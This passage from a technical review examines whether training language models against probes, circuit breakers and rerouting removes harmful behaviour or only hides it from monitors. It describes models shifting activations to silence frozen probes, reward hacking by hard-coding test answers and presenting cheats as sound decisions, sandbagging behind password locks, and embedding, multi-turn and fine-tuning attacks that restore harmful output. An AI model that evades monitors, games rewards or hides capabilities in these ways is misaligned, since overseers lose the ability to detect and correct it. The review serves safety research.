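Once the behaviour is fully hidden, it changes at the rate *r* − *κ*, so it survives only if the reward strengthens it faster than disguise weakens it. In this example, *r* is still 1 and *λ* is still 2, and the behaviour starts at full strength and fully visible. If *κ* = 0.5, the behaviour weakens to about 0.75 and then returns to full strength while hidden. If *κ* = 1.5, it vanishes while visibility is still about 0.73. The tool's reading falls to zero in both cases, so the developer could not tell from the reading alone which had happened.

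Work on chain of thought provides some evidence for the role of conflicting rewards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that Kaufmann and colleagues split the reward into one part for the final output and one for the reasoning, and classified the two before training as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. As they had predicted, training with conflicting parts made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. They also found conflicting rewards difficult to optimise, which suggests that disguise is not easy to learn. Activations may behave differently, because a model can rotate an internal vector without changing the words it writes.

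The two quantities distinguish the four methods, while the general warning against training on internals covers them all alike. For rerouting and latent adversarial training, *r* is close to zero until someone fine-tunes the model further. Preventative steering tries to reduce *r* by supplying the trait from outside. Concept ablation leaves the demand in the data unchanged and tries to make the unwanted way of meeting it harder than a harmless one.

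### Predictions on which the two views differ

The arguments on each side imply different results for the same experiments.

| Experiment | If the method only postpones evasion | If the method avoids evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Train for much longer on data that reward the trait | The trait returns by a route that the method does not cover | The trait stays away once the model has fitted the data harmlessly |
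| Compare data that allow a harmless lesson with data that do not | The method fails on both, but later where a harmless lesson exists | The method holds where a harmless lesson exists and fails where none does |
| Attack the finished model with attacks designed against that method | Attackers find harmful processing that runs on other activations | These attacks fail, as earlier unseen attacks did |
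| Fine-tune the finished model lightly on harmful data | The behaviour comes back quickly | The behaviour comes back about as slowly as a model without it would learn it |
| Ablate more directions, or search a larger region of activations | Useful abilities suffer before the trait is gone | Modest coverage is enough |

Nanda doesn't claim to know how such experiments would turn out, and he says his intuitions about which methods are dangerous need checking. Schoen expects that, in the meantime, AI companies will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replies that such a demonstration would be easy to produce, but that it should also show either that the method failed to achieve its purpose or that the tool it broke was worth keeping.

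The second row of the table best distinguishes the views. Both sides expect failure when the data leave no harmless lesson to learn, so such a failure is not evidence against McGrath or Nanda. Success when the harmless lesson is also the easy one is only weak evidence against the sceptics. Experiments are informative when a harmless lesson exists but is harder to learn than the bad one, and training continues long after the model first fits the data.

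## What happens when a detector's output is the training signal

All four methods are meant to improve on the simplest way to use a model's internals, which is to train the model on a detector's output. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and the results vary more than the general warning about evasion implies. They depend heavily on how the developer connects the detector to training.

### A shift that silences a probe

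Suppose an activation is a single number. Harmless text gives 0, harmful text gives 1, and a frozen probe flags anything above 0.5. Training then lowers every activation by 0.6, so harmless text gives −0.6 and harmful text gives 0.4. The frozen probe no longer flags the harmful text. But the two values are still 1 apart, so a new probe with its threshold at −0.1 separates them as well as the old one did. The model's behaviour can stay the same, because a later layer can add the 0.6 back.

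Gradient descent can find this shift easily because a penalty on a linear probe's score pushes every activation in the same direction, regardless of the text, and a constant offset is one of the simplest things a network can learn.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and a probe that guesses has 0.5. The shift keeps the scores in the same order, so the frozen probe's AUROC is still 1 even though the probe no longer flags anything. A high AUROC means that the activations still contain the information, but a monitor that keeps its old threshold may miss every harmful text.

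### Probes that follow the model

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an ICML 2026 workshop abstract, reports such a shift in real language models. The researchers used chat models that comply with harmful requests, either because someone had removed the direction behind their refusals or because they had never learned to refuse. They trained the models to lower a harmfulness probe's score while staying close to the original model. When the probe was frozen, the models' answers remained largely harmful. The activations had crossed the probe's fixed boundary, but harmfulness was still linearly readable from them.

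The researchers also tried updating the probe at every step. In one version they continued training the existing probe ("warm-retrained"), and in another they trained a new one from scratch ("reinitialised"). Both versions substantially reduced harmful compliance but made the models somewhat less useful.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the source of the frozen-probe result in the first section, describes similar experiments in more detail. At each step, the model writes answers, the probe scores the activations at one layer, and the gradient passes back through the probe into the model. The loss reaches zero only when every token is on the harmless side by a fixed margin. The researchers compared a single linear probe with a set of sixteen non-linear probes that together mark out a region of harmless activations. Harmfulness plateaued at a high level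 when either detector was frozen, but fell when the detector was continuously updated. The more elaborate boundary made little difference compared with updating.

The one-dimensional example suggests why updating the probe helps. Once the threshold has moved to −0.1, harmful text at 0.4 is above it again, and a further shift would lower the penalty only until the next update. To lower the penalty permanently, training has to narrow the gap between harmful and harmless activations. In principle, a model could do this and still write harmful answers, which would be a more serious kind of obfuscation because a newly trained probe would fail too.

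In these experiments the answers changed instead. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama 3 8B model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The models seldom refused outright. They usually reinterpreted the request as an innocent one or changed the subject to something harmless. One guess is that training moved the activations on a harmful request towards those on a harmless one, and the later layers continued from those activations.

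The method also improved honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against deception probes on sixteen of its layers. The model then contradicted its own stated beliefs less often under pressure and kept its general abilities. Before training, it agreed to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. Afterwards, it offered to help structure an argument but insisted that the dinosaur was real.

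These results conflict with Nanda's expectation that regularly retraining the probe does more damage than freezing it. As he expected, a fresh probe worked after training against a frozen one. But a fresh probe also worked after training against a continuously updated one, where he expected the representations to become hard to read. He could still be right when the pressure to hide information is stronger. In *Toy model of activation obfuscation*, a small artificial network could do its task only by hiding a quantity from a constantly retrained probe. It learned to do so, and a fresh linear probe then did little better than chance. The chat models were under much less pressure to hide anything, since nothing in their training rewarded harmful answers.

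A readable signal shows only that monitoring remains possible, and the evidence of better behaviour is the fall in harmful answers. In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers refitted the probes on the same labelled collection of harmful and harmless answers throughout. If a probe still separates those answers, the model can tell them apart, but it could do so whether it had lost all tendency to write harmful answers or had merely suppressed that tendency.

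The trained models resisted an attack that deletes the direction responsible for refusals, but they rarely refuse anyway, so the attack had little to delete. A more informative test of robustness would be to look for a direction that produces the innocent reinterpretations and delete that.

### Choosing answers and penalising activations

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used toxicity probes in two ways on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments, and a probe chose the least and most toxic as a pair. For comparison, they also ran DPO on pairs chosen by a classifier that read only the text.

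The second was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to predict the toxic comments. Here the researchers added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, aiming to let the model learn from unfiltered data without becoming more toxic.

The tests after training used two further kinds of probe: held-out probes, fitted before training but not used in it, and retrained probes, fitted to the finished model.

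| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

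The untrained model gave toxic answers 22 or 23 per cent of the time, so DPO with probes reduced toxicity by more than a third. The penalty in fine-tuning had almost no effect. The researchers measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 38 and 35 per cent is three answers, and they ran each experiment only once. When they tried penalties up to a thousand times stronger and three ways of combining the ten probes, toxicity ranged from 32 to 42 per cent and did not fall steadily as the penalty grew.

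The fine-tuning set-up makes evasion likely. The text is fixed and toxic, so the model can lower the penalty only by changing the activations it computes on that text, while the rest of the loss rewards it for predicting toxic comments well. Wehner and Fritz believe that the probe's scores fell but stayed in roughly the same order, so that lowering the threshold restores most of the accuracy. This is the shift from the one-dimensional example, and it explains how the AUROC can stay high even if the penalty has failed.

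They suggest a different explanation for the DPO result, which is that learning to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones encourages the model to keep the features that the probes detect. A simpler explanation is that the researchers ran the probes only on the original model, to choose the pairs, so changes in its activations during training could not affect which answers were preferred.

Neither explanation accounts for the first row of the table. Choosing answers by their text alone seems to have made toxicity harder to detect from the model's internals than choosing them by probe did. This may partly be noise, because a model that is toxic only 11 per cent of the time provides few toxic examples for fitting and testing a probe. If the effect is real, ordinary training on outputs can also damage a detector. Some of the damage seen with a method that acts on internals might then have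 happened anyway, so a study of any such method needs a control run that doesn't use internals.

Using ten probes instead of one left toxicity more readable in DPO but made no clear difference in fine-tuning. This is less benefit than one might expect, given that the ten probes pointed in very different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can retrain a probe afterwards has little need for an ensemble.

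They also admit that they cannot tell whether DPO eliminated the toxic reasoning or the model still has toxic representations and merely writes inoffensive answers. A retrained probe's AUROC of 0.992 is compatible with either explanation.

### A probe in the loss and a probe in the reward

In williawa's comparison, the gradient passes through a probe in the loss but not through a probe in the reward. The update rule of reinforcement learning shows what difference this makes. The model writes an answer *y*, receives a reward *R*(*y*) that includes the probe's penalty, and its weights *θ* move in the direction

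*A*(*y*) × ∇ log *π*(*y*),

where *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model writes *y*, ∇ is the gradient with respect to *θ*, and *A*(*y*) is the amount by which *R*(*y*) exceeds the reward for a typical answer. The probe affects only the number *A*(*y*). The gradient comes entirely from the probability of the text.

The weight change described earlier lowers all activations by 0.6 at one layer and adds 0.6 back at the next. When the probe is in the loss, this change lowers the penalty, so gradient descent pushes the weights towards it. When the probe is in the reward, ∇ log *π*(*y*) has no component in that direction, because the change does not affect the probability of any answer. The update makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it does not push the model to disguise the activations behind a given answer.

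*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, proves this for standard policy-gradient methods, the family the formula belongs to. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 literature review on LessWrong, the paper still finds that these methods exert indirect pressure, because they favour whatever answers the probe does not flag. Some models that cheated on programming tasks presented the cheat as a sound engineering decision. Others filled their answers with noise, or cheated in the part that counted and then openly admitted it.

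### Goodfire's probe on a frozen copy

The best-known use of a probe as a reward is Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims and to correct the ones it made. Checking facts by web search is slow and expensive, so the researchers trained probes to predict the labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, had given a set of examples.

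One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a passage that does so. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by two other scores, one for legibility and one for staying on topic.

The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text, so the trained model's own activations have no effect on its reward. The trained model could still evade the probes by writing bad corrections that they rate as good. The legibility and relevance scores are partly meant to prevent this.

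After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which helped it avoid further errors. The untrained model gained about 25 points in the same way, so much of this part is due to the monitoring system. The remaining 13 came from corrections and retractions fixing individual claims, when the system picked the best of 32 candidates for each.

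The 10-point improvement is the relevant figure for judging whether training changed the model's ordinary behaviour. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the improvement did not come from saying less. It also could not come merely from scoring well on the reward probes, because Gemini graded the final answers. But Gemini had also labelled the data for the probes, so any systematic errors it made could have affected both the training and the test. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

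The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, though the researchers tested this in only one run. Goodfire's blog post on the work, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment does show that this amount of reinforcement learning did not ruin the probes as a side effect, but it can't establish Goodfire's conclusion, because changing representations would not have increased the model's reward.

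Prasad and colleagues claim only that the intended behaviour was easier to learn than evading the probe in this case, and say that further optimisation might change this. Goodfire's McGrath says the approach held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Honest behaviour was also easy to find in this task, because a model can often earn a good reward by stating facts it has learned and saying when it doesn't have an answer.

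### Whether reinforcement learning only evades more slowly

Some critics on LessWrong think that moving the probe from the loss to the reward only delays the problem. They see reinforcement learning as a slower route to the same optimum, undetected misbehavior. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses, they expect long training to find and reinforce it, since the value of reinforcement learning is that it makes rare successes common.

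A simple calculation supports their point about rarity. If each update multiplies the odds of the undetected lie by 1.5, about 23 updates raise its frequency from one attempt in 10,000 to one in two. But, as with the missed cheat in the previous section, the odds grow like this only while lying gets more reward than honest work.

Defenders reply that the two set-ups can produce different results, since training favours a change like the shift of 0.6 only when a probe is in the loss. The critics answer that a model's activations cause its actions, so training that reinforces an undetected lie also reinforces the activations that produced it.

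Both sides are partly right, because they describe different forms of obfuscation. Using a probe in the reward creates no direct pressure towards activation obfuscation, but it can still lead to policy obfuscation. The two forms can also combine. Activations may drift during training for unrelated reasons, and if the drift stops the probe from flagging some dishonest answers, the reward will start to favour those answers. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this, because drift in the trained model can't change the probe's output.

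*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment in *The Obfuscation Atlas* where such drift occurred. The models could see the test that would score their code, and they learned to hard-code the expected answer. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even when the reward included no probe penalty. Adding a penalty did not increase the drift. A new probe fitted to the same task still detected the hard-coding perfectly.

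The models also called hard-coding acceptable more often, in 45 to 65 per cent of responses, up from 10 to 40 per cent. The review infers that they had come to represent the cheat as honest. If so, a deception probe would stop flagging the cheat because the model no longer classed it as deception, rather than because the signal was disguised. A probe for deception in general may not solve this problem.

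There is fairly encouraging evidence that the penalty improves behaviour. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, stronger penalties for triggering the probe and for departing from the original model made honest policies much more likely in all four models tested. When both penalties were strong enough, honest models passed the tests as often as models trained without an incentive to cheat. Retraining the probe during the run made little difference, but it was decisive in the harmfulness experiments, where the gradient passed through the probe.

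The review also cites an experiment by ariaw and colleagues on programming problems in which the model could tamper with its own evaluation. A penalty based on a probe with about 80 per cent accuracy eliminated reward hacking in every run. This penalty worked better than one based on a monitor that used the true answer but whose accuracy the researchers had deliberately reduced to 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating before the model cheated. A minority of runs still showed signs of evasion.

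According to the review, the evasion in Gupta and Jenner's *RL-Obfuscation* is consistent with these results because the models in that paper had no honest way to earn a high reward.

The critics' main prediction is about much longer training, which the published runs do not test well. In the Goodfire experiment, most of the improvement came by step 300, but the share of successful corrections was still rising when training stopped at step 360. A stronger test would continue well after honest improvement levels off, because a model could then raise its reward only by exploiting the probe's mistakes.

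## Representation rerouting: whether circuit breakers remove harmful processing or move it

Representation rerouting uses a loss that acts directly on the activations, as the unsuccessful training against a frozen probe did. Zou and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method removes a model's ability to produce harmful output. Testing this claim requires knowing whether attackers can still get harmful answers and what happens to the activations when an attack succeeds.

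### The training procedure

In the copied model, the researchers train low-rank adapters, small matrices that sit alongside the existing weights. Only layers 0 to 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers have adapters, so training doesn't change the weights in the last eleven.

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The researchers discarded any that closely resembled the requests in their main test. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse. For Llama-3, it also contains examples of proper refusals.

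The original and the copy read the same texts. Let *h* be the original's activation at some layer and token, and *h*′ the copy's. On the circuit-breaker set, the rerouting loss is

*L*ₛ = ReLU( *h* · *h*′ / (|*h*| |*h*′|) ).

The expression in brackets is the cosine similarity, which turns negative once the angle between the vectors exceeds 90 degrees. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so training gains nothing by pushing the angle past 90 degrees. The researchers apply this loss at layers 10 and 20. On the retain set, the loss is the ordinary (L2) distance between the two activations,

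*L*ᵣ = |*h* − *h*′|.

At step *t* of *T*, the total is

*L* = *a*(1 − *t*/2*T*) *L*ₛ + *a*(*t*/2*T*) *L*ᵣ,

where *a* is a constant. The two coefficients therefore start at (*a*, 0) and end at (*a*/2, *a*/2). For Llama-3, *a* is 10 and training lasts 150 steps, so the coefficients are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. The early steps mostly disrupt harmful text, and the later ones put more weight on keeping harmless text as it was. A run takes 20 minutes on a single chip, which is very little optimisation pressure by the standards of the sceptics' argument.

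Some of the harmful answers in the training data appear without the requests that led to them. Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so including a request would tend to put the model into the state that precedes a refusal. Rerouting that state could damage the refusals and miss the harmful processing. Without the request, the activations should be closer to those that follow a successful jailbreak. Adding these answers reduced the average attack success rate on Llama-3 from 5.8 to 2.5 per cent over six attacks. Leaving the refusal examples out of the retain set reduced it further, to 0.6 per cent, but made the model less capable.

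Zou and colleagues also tried sending harmful activations towards random directions instead of at a right angle to their original direction. On Llama-3, two versions of this failed to train, and a third left the attack success rate at 9.7 per cent. On Mistral-7B, a fixed random direction gave a lower attack success rate than the right angle (2.8 against 7.0 per cent) but also a lower conversation score. So the right angle isn't essential, and the protection seems to come from moving harmful activations somewhere the later layers cannot use.

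### What the loss permits

The quarter-turn from the first section takes the activation (3, 4) to (−4, 3). The dot product of the two vectors is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so the cosine and the loss are both zero. But the turn is reversible, since three more quarter-turns bring back (3, 4). A frozen probe that fires when the first number exceeds 2 no longer fires. A probe refitted to use the second number gives every activation the same score as before, because the turn moves the first number into the second place.

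To produce a harmful answer, the rest of the model, rather than a probe, has to use the activations. Suppose a later layer computes 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, and contributes to the answer in proportion to the result. It gets 5 from (3, 4) and 0 from (−4, 3). To get 5 from (−4, 3), it would need weights of −0.8 and 0.6. In the published procedure, the layers above 20 have fixed weights, and the loss acts on the activations just before they reach those layers. The adapted layers below could learn to use the turned activations, but nothing in the loss rewards them for it. A refitted probe could therefore read the harmful signal perfectly while the model could not use it. Only experiments can show whether real models behave this way.

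However, the later layers may still work after the activation has turned by a right angle. If training changes (3, 4) to (3, −2.25), the cosine is again zero, but a layer that uses only the first number still gets 3 and needs no adjustment. This is possible because the loss measures one overall angle, while each part of the model uses the activation along its own directions.

Training could also lower the cosine by adding a large new component to the activation. If (3, 4, 0) becomes (3, 4, 50), the cosine falls to about 0.1 even though the first two numbers haven't changed. Llama's layers rescale each activation to a standard size before using it, so the first two numbers would shrink to about a tenth of their former size. The harmful content would still be there, but it would be much weaker than the new component.

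Real circuit breakers may do something similar. Zou and colleagues compared the two models on the opening words of a harmful answer. The cosine similarity between their activations began to fall sharply at layer 10, the first layer with a rerouting loss, and the activations often became much longer, although the loss does not control their length. A pure rotation would have left the length unchanged. We can't tell from the extra length whether the old components survive, but it does make the intervention easy to notice. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when a circuit breaker has been triggered, so that the system can stop and give a clear refusal.

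### The results of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, and added several attacks of their own. The training used none of these attacks. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for selected conditions, the average over all ten conditions (including no attack), and two measures of general ability.

| Test | Mistral-7B | With rerouting | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting |
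|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient search for added tokens | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Supplying the answer's opening words | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering the activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of ten conditions | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
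| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (average, %) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

By comparison, a Mistral model that other researchers had trained against one particular attack averaged 31.7 per cent over the same conditions and lost much more conversational ability than the rerouted model. Rerouting also reduced compliance under attack from 91.0 to 14.3 per cent in a model that accepts images. When the researchers forced an AI agent to begin a harmful action, rerouting reduced its compliance from 82 to 14 per cent. The main drawback was more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent for Llama-3.

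On Llama-3, rerouting helped most against attacks that supply the opening words of the answer or steer the activations. Both attacks get past the decision to refuse, and ordinary refusal training does little to stop the model after that. Rerouting still interrupts the answer, typically after a few harmful words, and the rest is nonsense. This is evidence against the most worrying version of the quarter-turn, in which later layers can still use the altered activations, because the text should then have stayed coherent.

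In the same paper, the researchers compared rerouting with probes trained on the same two sets of text. They stopped the original model whenever a probe flagged a token, and set the threshold so that the probes and the circuit breaker interfered with harmless requests about equally often. Over five conditions on Llama-3, attacks succeeded 32.6 per cent of the time with no defence, 9.0 per cent with a linear probe, 6.8 per cent with a small non-linear probe and 3.1 per cent with rerouting. For Mistral, the figures were 80.6, 19.0, 14.3 and 11.2 per cent.

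Recognising harmful activations is thus enough to provide much of the protection. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the attackers could optimise against the rerouted model but had no knowledge of the probes. Even so, it suggests that a circuit breaker is like a detector and a response that training has merged into the weights. If so, it should fail on harmful answers whose activations don't resemble those in its training set. An ablation on Llama-3 is consistent with this. The researchers trained separate circuit breakers on six categories of harm, and each worked best on its own category, though broad categories transferred better than narrow ones.

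### Stronger attacks

Stronger attacks on circuit breakers succeeded more often. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the attack on input embeddings, the vectors that a model normally looks up for each token. An attacker who can set these vectors directly isn't restricted to real text. Schwinn and Geisler suspected that the original success rates were too low, because unconstrained attacks of this kind usually reach 100% in other fields.

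A better optimiser and starting point raised the attack's success rate on the rerouted Llama-3 from 9.6 to 51.7 per cent without extra computation, which shows that the original search was weak. On Mistral the rate rose from 15.7 to 57.2 per cent. When the researchers generated up to 20 answers per request during the attack instead of judging one, the rate reached 100 per cent on both models, partly because one harmful answer among many was enough to count as a success. A manual check of 20 answers that the automatic judge had marked as harmful found one mistake, but the attack had produced other answers to that request that were harmful.

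Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for a model that a company hosts, because customers can send only text. It matters mostly for models with public weights. The same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so it didn't expose a weakness specific to rerouting. But its success on the rerouted models contradicts the claim that they had lost the ability to produce harmful output.

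Text-only attacks have also succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and reached a 100 per cent success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The paper compares this failure to early work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of weak attacks gave little protection against attackers who adapted to the defence. The low average success rates of 2024 are therefore best read as results against attacks that were not designed to defeat circuit breakers.

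Multi-turn conversations are a further problem, and Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn ones. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran an automated attack that approaches a harmful request gradually, with 20 attempts on each of ten topics. It succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time on the original Llama-3 and 54.2 per cent on the rerouted model. The effect varied widely by topic. Rerouting lowered the success rate from 55.6 to 7.1 per cent on one topic, but on another the rate rose from 52.9 to 62.5 per cent. With only 20 attempts per topic, chance could account for much of this variation.

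### Missed states and moved processing

A circuit breaker can fail in two ways. An attack may lead the model to a harmful answer through states that training never rerouted, so the breaker doesn't trigger. Or the breaker may trigger and rotate the activations, but later layers may use them anyway. Only the second failure would mean that the harmful processing had moved, as in the quarter-turn example. Both failures give the attacker a harmful answer, so a success rate cannot distinguish them.

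Bullwinkel and colleagues trained new probes on each model's activations to separate texts in the circuit-breaker set from texts in the retain set. The probes classified tokens from unseen examples with an accuracy of 0.997 on the original Llama-3 and 0.999 on the rerouted one. A new probe can therefore still detect harmful text after rerouting, at least text like that in the training set. This is the opposite of activation obfuscation. The loss should have this effect, because it pushes activations for the circuit-breaker set away and holds those for the retain set in place. The probe may be detecting the change made by rerouting rather than harmfulness itself, but that could be just as useful for a monitor.

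The researchers then applied the probes to the final answers in five successful multi-turn attacks, keeping each answer's text the same and changing only what came before it. When a direct harmful request came first, the probes classified many of the answer's tokens as harmful. When the full conversation came first, they classified far fewer as harmful, and the activations mostly lay among those for harmless text. The original model showed the same trend, so rerouting did not create these harmless-looking states. The attack seems to have succeeded because the model could already produce a harmful answer from states that don't look harmful and so don't trigger the circuit breaker.

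This evidence comes from only five conversations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to some other difference between long conversations and the single-turn texts used to fit them. Still, it conflicts with the premise that every harmful answer passes through the same recognisable states. Work on monitors also gives reason to doubt that premise. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that defences which scan activations, such as probes, are vulnerable to attacks that keep those activations inconspicuous.

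A more direct test would measure the angle between the original and rerouted models' activations while the rerouted model writes a coherent harmful answer. If the angle stays small, the attack has avoided the rerouting. If it is close to 90 degrees, the later layers must be using activations the method was meant to make useless. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured probe readings instead of this angle, so their results favour the explanation that the attack avoids the rerouting, without ruling out that later layers use the rerouted activations.

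### What remains in the weights

The rerouted model keeps all the original weights and adds adapters on top. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly, so the procedure cannot have erased anything from the weights. Whether it has removed harmful processing depends on whether the model can still use what those weights contain while the adapters are attached.

The ability to write harmful answers is probably spread across too much of the model for a small change to delete. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by removing selected weights within a limited range of layers. Removing them from a narrow band of layers disabled refusal, which the paper compares to a gate in front of capabilities that remain intact. The weights behind harmful answers were spread over much more of the model, and the researchers found no similarly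 narrow band where removing weights disabled those answers. Rerouting may therefore add a second gate in front of the same capabilities, one that comes after refusal and is harder to get around.

Researchers can test this on models with a deliberately hidden ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and used circuit-breaking to make the ability harder to reach without the password. Prompting still brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on programming tasks.

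Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried to open such locks by editing activations. Their method sets an activation's position along the direction that separates a model's honest state from its withholding state to the honest value. It recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance in eleven models with an ordinary password lock. When the researchers added rerouting to a lock of their own, the same edit recovered nothing (−11 per cent), and fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered at most 19 per cent. The model still answered almost as well as before when given the password.

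Le and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the rerouted activations back to the unlocked ones. The map reproduced the unlocked activations closely, but the model's answers did not improve. Their explanation is that the adapters in later layers break the corrected activation again. The map may instead have captured what all unlocked activations have in common and missed what distinguishes one question from the next. If Le and colleagues are right, the quarter-turn example is too simple, because reversing the turn at one layer is not enough when the next layer turns the activation again.

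The results were different on the model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The edit recovered 89 per cent of the hidden performance when Le and colleagues measured only which answer the model favoured. But the edited model's text was largely incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35 per cent when they counted only coherent answers. The edit sets the same value for every question, so it cannot have supplied the answers. The model still had the knowledge, and rerouting had mainly damaged its ability to write about it. Finding both the knowledge and the damage required testing the model's choice of answer as well as its written text.

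These models can't show what happens in an ordinary circuit breaker, because their makers designed them to keep the ability and show it when given the password. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using rerouting and seven other methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, with no password to restore it. They then attacked each model with five methods that change the input and six that change its activations or weights.

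| Accuracy on hazardous biology questions | Original Llama-3-8B | After rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Best attack on the input | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Best attack on activations or weights | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so the rerouted model appears to know nothing in the first two rows. Rerouting had the best overall score of the eight methods for losing the knowledge while keeping other abilities. The last row shows that most of the knowledge could still be recovered. Fine-tuning attacks were especially effective across the methods, and Che and colleagues report that such attacks can undo state-of-the-art methods within 16 training steps. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, which might have taught the model a little. But a few steps are unlikely to teach a whole field, so nearly all the recovered knowledge was probably there already.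 Fine-tuning a model that had never learned the material would be a useful control.

The 0.28 result for attacks on the input is not directly comparable with the 100 per cent that later attackers achieved, because the tests differ. Che and colleagues required a single attack to work on every question, which is harder than adapting the attack to each request. They also measured multiple-choice knowledge in one subject rather than willingness to write harmful text in general.

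In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation for the quick recovery. They argue that crude attempts to remove knowledge disrupt general representations that harmful and harmless abilities share. An attacker's fine-tuning data use the same representations, so training on them repairs the damage and makes the harmful knowledge usable again. On this account, the knowledge stays where it was, undisguised, while the representations it depends on are disrupted.

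*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It found that methods for removing knowledge mostly change the dominant components of a representation, which further training restores first. Changing minor components instead made the knowledge harder to recover. The paper tested other methods, but rerouting plausibly has the same weakness, because the cosine depends most on an activation's largest components. Training can bring an activation to a right angle with the original by changing those components and leaving many smaller ones alone, just as (3, −2.25) kept its first number.

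The experiments are strong evidence that circuit breakers don't remove harmful processing. Prompts, embeddings and fine-tuning can all bring back harmful output that the model no longer gives under weaker tests, which is concealment in the plain sense used in the first section. There is much less evidence that rerouting teaches a model to continue harmful processing in a disguised form. When the circuit breaker activates, the text usually becomes incoherent, and a newly trained probe easily detects the change. The known failures look more like gaps in what the training covered, or damage that later training repairs.

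The published procedure also gives the model little chance to learn to disguise harmful processing. It runs for 150 steps, never rewards harmful answers and leaves the upper layers fixed. A harder test would train every layer and apply the rerouting loss for thousands of steps while other training data rewarded harmful answers. The upper layers could then learn to use the rerouted activations, and doing so would lower the loss.

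## Latent adversarial training: how far protection extends beyond the perturbations searched

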